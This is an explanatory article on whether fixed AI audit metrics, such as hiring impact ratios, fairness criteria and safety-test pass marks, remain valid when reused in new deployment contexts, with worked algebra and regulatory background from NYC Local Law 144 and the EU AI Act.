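# Do fixed AI audit metrics stay valid when reused in other deployment contexts?

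## What an audit metric claims, and what changes when it is reused

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system to judge whether it is safe, fair or accurate enough for a particular use. The developer, an outside firm or a public authority may carry it out. Most audits rely on an audit metric, a quantity that the auditor computes from the system's behaviour and treats as evidence. Examples are the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses and the gap between the rates at which a hiring tool passes men and women. Many audits also have a pass mark, the value at which the auditor considers the system acceptable.

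Good metrics take a lot of work to design, so people reuse them. An auditor may apply a ratio from hiring to loans, or use test prompts written for a general chatbot to approve a medical assistant. This changes the deployment context, which includes the users, the task, the surrounding software and the consequences of a mistake. The same score can support the auditor's conclusion in one context but not in the other.

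Public authorities increasingly depend on such scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists where the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks, which are fixed combinations of test data and metrics. Benchmarks will help determine whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough, and which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

### One audit, taken apart

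New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has gone through a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) supplied the method. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, for each sex and each race or ethnicity category. An audit built on this rule has six parts:

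- A construct, meaning the property of interest, which nobody can observe directly. Here it is fairness between groups of applicants.
- A metric. Here it is the impact ratio, which Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* gives as one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The rule also allows a version with scoring rates in place of selection rates.
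- Test data. The rule calls for "historical data", which means records from employers' real use of the tool.
- A scorer, which turns each raw output into something countable. In hiring this is just the rule for who counts as selected. In a safety audit it is often a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) with a rubric and a threshold.
- A pass mark. A common choice is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that treats a lower ratio as a sign of adverse impact.
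- A claim, such as "this tool does not put women at a disadvantage at this employer".

Reusing a metric can change everything except the metric itself. Another employer has different applicants. A bank that uses the ratio for loans needs a different construct, because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, while a job interview rarely harms anyone. The claim can also change while the numbers stay the same, as when "fair at this employer last year" becomes "fair" in a sales brochure.

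The tool that scores a metric can also change. RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of prompts for testing whether a language model produces toxic text, relies on an outside service, the Perspective API, to rate the output. Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that this service is due to close. Auditors who keep using the prompts will need another scorer, so the metric will mean something somewhat different under the same name. The systems being tested had already changed. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the benchmark could no longer tell several versions of GPT apart by 2023, but it was still widely used after 2024.

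*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template that helps to expose such changes. In the template, an evaluation measures the *amount* of a *concept* in a *population* of *instances*. An auditor can specify those four terms for the old and new contexts and see which differ.

### Five numbers from one set of decisions

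Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. Suppose also that exactly 50 people in each group could do the job well, though a real employer would seldom know this.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suited applicants who advance | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Unsuited applicants who advance | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
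| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/40 = 0.875 |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 |

The true positive rate is the share of suited applicants who advance, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants who advance. The positive predictive value is the share of advancing applicants who are suited. In this example, suited women advance less often than suited men, and a larger share of the women who advance are suited. Both differences suggest that the tool holds women to a higher standard. But the impact ratio is exactly 0.80, so it does not fall below the four-fifths threshold.

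The tool could then be used by another employer, where 50 men and 40 women again advance but only 25 of those 40 women are suited. If there are 50 suited women among the applicants as before, the true positive rate for women drops to 0.50, their false positive rate rises to 0.30 and their positive predictive value falls to 0.625. The impact ratio is still 0.80. The ratio is easy to compute because its formula doesn't use data on who was suited, but for the same reason an auditor who computes only that ratio cannot notice the difference.

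Choosing among these rates is partly a value judgment. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US justice system that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues compared error rates and found the tool unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, compared predictive values and called it fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Jacobs and Wallach interpret this as a disagreement about what fairness is, which the mathematics obscured. If they are right, an auditor who reuses a fairness metric also adopts the idea of fairness behind it, which people in the new context may not share.

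### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a method from political science for writing down the steps between an idea and a score. They separate four levels and use text that demeans social groups as their running example.

The background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning text", about any group. The systematized concept is one explicit definition. An auditor might limit it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measurement instruments, which put the definition into practice, are the annotators, their guidelines, and a rule for adding up how often each pattern occurs. Applying the instruments to a set of outputs gives the measurements.

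Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for often going straight from a background concept to an instrument without explicitly defining the concept. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only loosely, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Without an explicit definition, anyone who wants to reuse such a test has little basis for checking whether it fits the new context.

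An audit's result also depends on which outputs the auditor samples. A sample of typical use shows how often an ordinary user will see demeaning text, while a sample of hostile use is better for finding weak spots to repair, so one can't replace the other. An auditor also can't simply replay users' messages from an older product through a new one, because what people type depends on the system's previous replies.

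Wallach and colleagues conclude that auditors must re-examine validity whenever an instrument moves to a new context, with a higher standard of evidence where the stakes are high. They accept reusing an existing instrument if somebody can show that it is valid enough for the new purpose. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines attacks that testers mount against AI systems to find failures. It argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement, and that applying it in a different setting does not by itself make the result invalid.

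### Validity belongs to the claim

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular claim drawn from a score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is decent evidence that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, since the techniques overlap, but weak evidence that it can reason like a human expert, which takes common sense and adaptability that olympiad problems barely test. The further a claim goes beyond what the tester measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some theorists disagree, but several professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse this view.

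On this view, metrics can still be reused in other contexts. If olympiad accuracy reliably predicts textbook accuracy, an auditor may use it for that purpose even if nobody can say exactly which ability the olympiad measures. The pass mark needs its own support, though. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of a wrong classification. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also denies that any universal accuracy threshold establishes validity. According to the paper, providers should supply evidence of a system's capabilities and limits, and deployers must justify that the evidence applies to their own workflow.

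Evidence for validity comes in several kinds, and a metric can have one kind and lack another.

Content validity is whether a test covers the relevant parts of a construct and leaves out the rest. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach observe that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. An audit that checks the tool's predictions against arrest records has the same two faults.

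Convergent validity means that a metric agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it does not track different constructs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested both by comparing how 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly, so an auditor cannot swap one for another and keep the same claim. The weak agreement does not prove that any one of them is bad, because two benchmarks may define "bias" or "refusal" in different and equally defensible ways. There was also a failure of discriminant validity. BBQ-accuracy, a score on a question set for detecting social bias, is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, but it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other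 bias benchmarks.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts something outside the test that should be related to the construct. Jacobs and Wallach use an example from Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied software that picks US patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated cost as a stand-in for need. Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. The software could still have passed an audit of how well it predicted costs.

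External validity is whether a result holds in other settings, and reuse tests it most directly. Suppose an auditor measures refusals with single English prompts, then vouches for an assistant that holds long conversations in Hindi. The refusal rate may be sound for the English prompts and still not hold for the Hindi conversations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that construct validity in one condition does not guarantee that the instrument measures the same thing in another. Invariance testing checks whether the instrument behaves equivalently in both conditions. Without it, a lower refusal rate in Hindi could mean that the model behaves differently in Hindi or that the scorer does.

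According to Jacobs and Wallach, a measurement's validity also depends on the consequences of using it. For example, some US school districts used statistical scores of teacher effectiveness in decisions about teachers' jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

### Random and systematic error

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a difference too large to reflect a real change in his teaching.

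A small equation separates this fault from invalidity. Write a single measurement as

*m* = *h* + *b* + *e*

where *h* is the true value, *b* is a systematic error and *e* is a random error that averages zero. Jacobs and Wallach use a version without *b* for an unbiased ruler. The average of many measurements settles on *h* + *b*, so repetition removes the random error and leaves the systematic one untouched. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, accordingly assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. A judge model that always mistook one dialect for abuse would be very reliable.

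The systematic error *b* can vary with the context. When an auditor compares two systems on the same data with the same scorer, *b* cancels out if it is equal for both, so a biased metric can still rank systems correctly. But a pass mark compares *h* + *b* with a fixed number, so if *b* is larger in the new context, a system can pass there on measurement error alone. The error can also differ between groups within one dataset, which matters for any fairness metric. For example, men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men overstate it by more.

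### How much evidence benchmark designers supply

Auditors who reuse a test would like the paper that introduced it to include evidence of its validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how often such papers do. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and human reviewers kept 445. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers for what each set out to measure, its task, its metric and its claims.

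Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were especially common in alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About four in ten reused data from earlier benchmarks, so much of the reuse happens before an audit begins. Bean and colleagues advise designers who reuse data to document their changes and report results on the old and new versions together.

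These percentages are approximate. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. A benchmark with gaps can still be useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, and doubt its validity only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

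### The case for a fixed metric

Keeping a metric fixed still has advantages. Fixed tests are comparatively cheap and quick, as Eriksson and colleagues note, so developers can run them throughout development, and outsiders can use them to compare models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that organisations test safety with different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts, which makes their results hard to compare. Salaudeen and colleagues report that training methods which raise scores on several shared benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too. A fixed protocol also leaves a company less room to choose a flattering test. Branford and Kraft recount how Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's team had used different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks to get better results. A rule that names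 the tests in advance and requires the same model for all of them would have prohibited this, and an auditor who designs a new metric for every context gives up some of that protection.

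## Which fairness metrics survive a change of population: the mathematics

Simple algebra gives an exact answer to part of the question of whether group fairness metrics can be reused. These metrics depend on a few rates, and the algebra shows which of those rates change when the population changes.

### Three criteria

Most group fairness metrics measure how far a system is from one of three ideals:

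- Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group. An impact ratio of 1 is demographic parity, and the four-fifths rule tolerates a limited departure from it.
- Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) in every group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the same TPR.
- Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value in every group, so that a favourable decision is equally likely to be right whoever receives it.

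The imaginary hiring tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women fails all three.

### When only the base rates move

A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the predicted outcome, such as the share of applicants who are suited or of patients who are ill. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, start with a hospital whose risk model satisfied equalised odds on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group but not in another. The question is whether the hospital should expect the model to still satisfy equalised odds.

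The answer depends on the assumption that, within each group, the mix of symptoms and other features stays the same among ill patients and among healthy patients. Only the proportion of ill to healthy patients may change, and the size of that change may differ between groups.

Under that assumption, a short proof shows that equalised odds is preserved. A classifier's output depends only on a person's features and perhaps their group. If the ill members of group B have the same mix of features in both years, an unchanged classifier flags the same share of them, and that share is the TPR. The same argument for healthy members fixes the FPR. Each group keeps both rates, so a classifier that satisfied equalised odds still does, and a violation of 0.03 stays at 0.03. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already noted this invariance in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution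 Shift*.

Selection rates behave differently. Let *p* be a group's base rate. A share *p* of the group is suited, and the classifier selects them at the TPR. The remaining 1 − *p* are unsuited, and it selects them at the FPR. Adding the two gives

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

With the error rates fixed, this is a straight line in *p* with slope TPR − FPR. The predictive value is the suited part of that sum divided by the whole:

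predictive value = *p* × TPR / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

Both quantities contain *p*, so both can change when *p* does. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each of two groups. At the old site, half of each group is suited. At the new site, half of group A is still suited, but only a fifth of group B is.

| | Group A, both sites | Group B, old site | Group B, new site |
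|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Predictive value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Impact ratio, B to A | | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The classifier is unchanged, but its impact ratio falls from 1.00 at the old site to 0.64 at the new one, well below the four-fifths threshold. Half of the people it selects from group B are now unsuited, compared with a fifth before. Moving in the other direction can make a tool look fairer than it did, so a vendor with a score of 0.64 at the new site could take the same product to the old one and report 1.00 without fixing anything.

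Small changes in base rates matter less, because the impact ratio can fall as low as 0.8 and still pass. In this example, group B's base rate can fall from 0.50 to one third before the ratio drops below 0.8. An auditor who knows the error rates and roughly knows the new base rates can do this calculation before anyone deploys the tool.

Because of this slope, the better a classifier separates suited from unsuited people, the more its selection rates follow the base rates. A perfect classifier would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B at the new site, for an impact ratio of 0.4, while one that picked people by coin toss would keep a ratio of 1. Chen and colleagues show that, for two groups, the gap in selection rates can grow by at most the sum, over the groups, of the change in base rate times the distance between TPR and FPR. Here that bound is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which equals the gap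 that opened up. The bound is looser when both groups' selection rates move in the same direction, since the changes then partly cancel.

### Can parity hold at both sites?

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier generally cannot satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates. The argument is one subtraction. Parity at the old site means that the two groups' selection rates are equal there, and parity at the new site means the same with the new base rates. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

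(change in A's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in B)

Parity holds at both sites only if the changes in base rates satisfy this equation. They always do if the classifier is uninformative, with TPR equal to FPR in both groups. Otherwise, it depends on how much each group's base rate changes. In the worked example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so both base rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points, and parity breaks if only one changes.

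Parity does not always survive when every group's base rate changes by the same proportion, although Asiaee and Aryan remark that it does. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 in both groups but an FPR of 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B selects half of each group when their base rates are 0.50 and 0.25. If both base rates halve, it selects 35% of A and 45% of B, a ratio of 0.78. Proportional changes preserve existing parity only if the two FPRs are equal. The equation above gives the right condition. In this example, if A's base rate falls by 10 points from 0.50, B's has to fall by 15 points from 0.25, which makes both selection rates 44%.

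Predictive parity has a similar condition, which is easiest to state in terms of odds. The odds that a selected person is suited equal the odds that any member of the group is suited, multiplied by TPR/FPR. In the worked example, group B's base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so its predictive odds fall from 4 to 1. Predictive parity therefore holds at both sites only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups, which would be a coincidence that an auditor could not rely on.

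Asiaee and Aryan's experiments agree with the formulas. On synthetic data, the equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however far they moved the base rates, while the gap in selection rates rose from near zero to over 0.2. On a standard income-prediction dataset, an unadapted model had a selection-rate gap of 0.149 when the two groups' base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. In both cases, Asiaee and Aryan generated or resampled the data so that the assumption would hold. The experiments therefore test the algebra and the estimates, but provide little evidence about whether real populations behave this way.

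An auditor can estimate the base rate and predictive value at the new site without finding out who is suited there. If the tool selects 32% of group B, and its true and false positive rates are still 0.8 and 0.2, the base rate must be (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.2, and the positive predictive value is 0.8 × 0.2/0.32 = 0.5. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the true and false positive rates have not changed.

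### When the assumption fails

The error rates stay fixed only if features and labels keep their meaning. A disease code may cover milder cases at another hospital. One employer may label applicants "suited" based on a manager's rating, while the previous one used sales. Recorded reoffending can rise in a neighbourhood because police make more arrests for minor offences there, and the people arrested for them may have different records from those the tool learned to flag. In each case the base rate may change, but the mix of people given the label changes as well.

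The mix of strong and borderline candidates among suited applicants can change even when everyone agrees on who counts as suited. Suppose a tool selects 90% of the strong candidates and 50% of the borderline ones. A group's TPR is then 0.8 if three quarters of its suited applicants are strong, and 0.6 if only one quarter are. If the strong share falls from three quarters to one quarter in only one group, a tool that satisfied equalised odds now has a TPR gap of 0.2, even though no base rate has changed.

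*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) gives the general conditions. The equalised-odds gap carries over if the features have the same distribution at both sites among people with the same group and outcome. The demographic-parity gap carries over if the features have the same distribution at both sites within each group, regardless of outcome. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, so it can withstand a change in what the label means.

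| What differs at the new site, with the rest held fixed | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the groups | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates, with the same features for each outcome | Can break | Holds | Can break |
| Mix of features, with the same link from features to outcome | Can break | Can break | Can break |
| Link from features to outcome, with the same mix of features | Holds | Can break | Can break |

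The top row is the most reassuring, and *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) proves it for equalised odds. Even in that case, a claim about the whole population can fail. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. The gap is 40 percentage points at every site, but the overall selection rate falls from 80% towards 40% as the second group's share of the population grows.

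Which row describes a real move is an empirical question, and Chen and colleagues studied one case, models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used about 1.6 million records from a US Census Bureau survey, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. Between states, they found much stronger statistical evidence of a shift in the features, above all race, than in the income label. Within a state over time, the evidence was much stronger for a shift in the label. They report a difference of around two orders of magnitude in both comparisons. If this pattern is common, an old equalised-odds result is more trustworthy in the same place a few years later than in a new place today. But this is one dataset with one outcome, and the assumptions held only approximately.

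An auditor with labelled data from the new site can recompute the error rates to check whether they have changed. The sample does not have to be huge. With 100 suited people in a group, a TPR of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04, which is enough to detect a fall to 0.6 but not one to 0.77. Missing labels are often a bigger obstacle than sample size, since nobody knows whether a new borrower will repay until the loan has run for some time.

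### Guarantees for an unknown shift

An auditor who doesn't know how the new population will differ can consider every population within some distance of the audit data and report the worst fairness gap among them. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, do this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move, on average, to turn one population into another. The auditor picks a radius, and if the worst gap within it is below the tolerance, the classifier gets a certificate that covers all of those populations.

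The calculation is easiest to follow when each person's features may move by at most the radius, because only people within that distance of the classifier's decision boundary can cross it. Suppose the audit measures equal opportunity and finds that suited men pass 2 percentage points more often than suited women. Suppose also that 4% of suited men fail but are within the radius of passing, and 6% of suited women pass but are within the radius of failing. In the worst case, all of those men pass and all of those women fail, so the gap grows to 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 points. When the limit applies to the average movement instead, an algorithm allocates the total allowed movement to the people who add most to the gap per unit of movement.

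A single measured fairness gap is a weak basis for a certificate, even when the model and the population stay the same. In one experiment, Ehyaei and colleagues trained a single classifier per dataset, then measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people. On some datasets, such as one of home-equity loan applications, the results varied widely between samples.

The guarantee has a price, and an auditor should know what it leaves out:

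- It trusts the labels and group memberships completely. The populations it considers all have the same group sizes and base rates as the audit data, so the new site in the worked example is outside the set however large the radius. The method deals with shifts in features, and the equalised-odds theorem deals with shifts in base rates. Neither covers both.
- Somebody has to choose the radius and a way of measuring distance between people. The mathematics cannot tell an auditor how far away next year's applicants will be.
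- Small groups make certification harder. A simplified version of the test divides the share of people near the boundary by the share of the population in the smaller group. If 1% of people are near the boundary, this adds 0.02 to the gap when the smaller group is half the population, and 0.20 when it is a twentieth.
- The sample has to be large enough for the radius. Halving the radius can require four times as many people, and the sample must be an honest one, which a company that selects its own audit data may not supply.
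- The estimates are cautious by design. When Ehyaei and colleagues repeated the audit 10,000 times on the loan data, the worst-case figure usually exceeded the true gap. Some acceptable classifiers will therefore fail.

The algorithm also uses the slope of the model's scoring function to find the boundary, so an outsider who sees only decisions cannot run it as published.

A sharp guarantee requires some knowledge of what will change, so widening the set of populations does not solve the problem. Taturyan and colleagues examine sets defined by another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A set wide enough to include large changes in group sizes also includes populations whose features and labels have changed in arbitrary ways. The worst case comes from those populations, so the bound is almost uninformative about the change the auditor had in mind. Taturyan and colleagues get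 useful guarantees by allowing only group sizes to vary. Chen and colleagues get a usable bound for shifts in features if the auditor knows limits on how much more or less common each kind of person becomes. On the census data, their bound on the selection-rate gap between states was useful only for some decision thresholds.

### Why one classifier cannot meet every criterion

The same formulas explain why the criteria conflict even at a single site. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows, for reoffending scores like those of COMPAS, that if two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same predictive value in both, it cannot also have the same true and false positive rates in both. This follows from the odds formula. If the error rates are equal, TPR/FPR is the same in each group, so different base-rate odds produce different predictive odds. The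 exception is a tool that makes no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a parallel result for numerical risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in each group, and the average score to be equal across groups, both for people who have the outcome and for people who don't. A score can meet all these conditions only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. When base rates differ, a classifier with equal error rates across groups has equal selection rates only if it selects people at the same rate whether or not they have the outcome.

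At the new site, half of group A and a fifth of group B are suited. The operator keeps group A's threshold unchanged, which gives a selection rate of 0.50 and a predictive value of 0.80, and may set a separate threshold for group B. The error rates below are invented, but one scoring model could produce all of them.

| What the operator equalises | TPR in B | FPR in B | Selection rate in B | Predictive value in B | Impact ratio |
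|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Selection rates | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Predictive values | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Equalising predictive values halves the chance that a suited member of group B is selected. With equal selection rates, nearly two thirds of the people selected from group B are unsuited. Asiaee and Aryan observed the same kind of trade-off when they adjusted thresholds on synthetic data to restore demographic parity after a shift. The selection-rate gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in predictive values rose from 0.144 to about 0.23.

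Which of these errors matters most depends on how the decision affects people. A lender has reason to watch predictive values because a bad loan can do harm. In screening for a treatable disease, missed cases do the most harm, so the TPR comes first. Where the law applies to group outcomes, as US employment law does, selection rates matter whatever the error rates are. Asiaee and Aryan accept that their theorems do not settle this choice, and they rightly warn against using base-rate shift to explain away legitimate complaints. If arrests are used as a proxy for crimes and the police arrest one group more readily, policing has produced part of the difference in base rates, and a tool with equal error rates on arrest labels may still be unfair.

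Reusing an audit metric makes it harder to notice that the choice of metric matters. In the worked example, the classifier satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the old site, where the base rates were equal. An auditor there would have reached the same favourable verdict with any of the three. At the new site only equalised odds still holds, so the verdict depends on which metric the auditor originally chose.

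## Why a pass mark for low stakes does not settle high stakes

A system can also move to a use where the people are similar but its mistakes do more damage. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' messages and pass the urgent ones to staff. If the model misses an urgent message, a customer waits until the next morning. If a clinic uses the same model for patients' messages, the missed message might come from someone having a stroke. The shop may have audited the model properly, and the results may even accurately predict its behavior at the clinic, but they could still be too weak for the clinic or measure the wrong thing.

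### Risk tiers follow the intended use

The EU AI Act divides uses of AI into four risk tiers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, including CV sorting, credit scoring and exam scoring, under strict requirements. Some other uses carry only transparency duties, and the rest are unregulated under the Act.

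Under Article 6 of the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. A provider can argue that a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

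Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define this as the use described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same language model can therefore be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants but not when a shop uses it at its help desk. Under the draft, a provider that markets a system as suitable for almost anything cannot avoid the high-risk tier through a one-line exclusion in its terms of service. A company that gives a lower-risk system a new, high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's obligations, including supplying evidence for the new use.

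The Act contains no numerical pass mark for that evidence. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Annex IV requires them to explain in writing why the metrics suit the specific system. A provider could cite a score from another use, but would have to explain why it fits the intended use.

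Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, note that "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does its task rather than the share of correct predictions. In most cases providers assess their own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect that even the harmonised standards, which are supposed to fill in the technical detail, will leave the hard value judgments to providers. One number seems unlikely to suit the whole tier, since a wrong exam score and a surgical robot's mistake do different kinds of harm.

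As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service keeps up to date.

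### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the shop's auditor sends the model 300 test messages and finds no harmful reply. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

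The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a trial without complications does not show that the risk is zero. The last column below is the bound multiplied by a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same calculation to turn a failure rate into an expected number of failures.

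| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Three hundred trials without a failure may be enough evidence when a failure is a rude reply to a customer, but a clinic needs much stronger evidence when a failure is advice to take a dangerous dose. A stricter pass mark on the observed failure rate wouldn't help, because a model with no observed failures would pass it anyway. The clinic has to set its pass mark on the upper confidence bound for the true failure rate instead. A model tested on too few trials then can't pass, even if it never fails in them.

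Any failure during testing increases the number of trials needed to show that a system's failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies in simulated environments, calculates that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the tolerated failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the 300 trials to about 690, while cutting the tolerated rate by a factor of 1,000 multiplies them by 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows a similar pattern with a rule that sets the required evidence by how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most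 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, a clean result must then be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. In the paper's calculation, this takes 915 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, the first number is comfortably within reach of existing practice and the last is out of reach.

Generating that many prompts is easy enough, but a person or a model has to grade the replies. If a judge model misses half of the harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies doubles, so 300 trials with no flagged replies support only "below 2%". If the judge also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a run of 300,000 produces about 30 false flags for people to check.

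### When test prompts differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the auditor draws prompts independently from the mix of messages the system will receive in use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not independent, so they are much closer to one trial than to 300. Testing on messages from a shop's customers also gives little evidence of how the model answers questions about medication.

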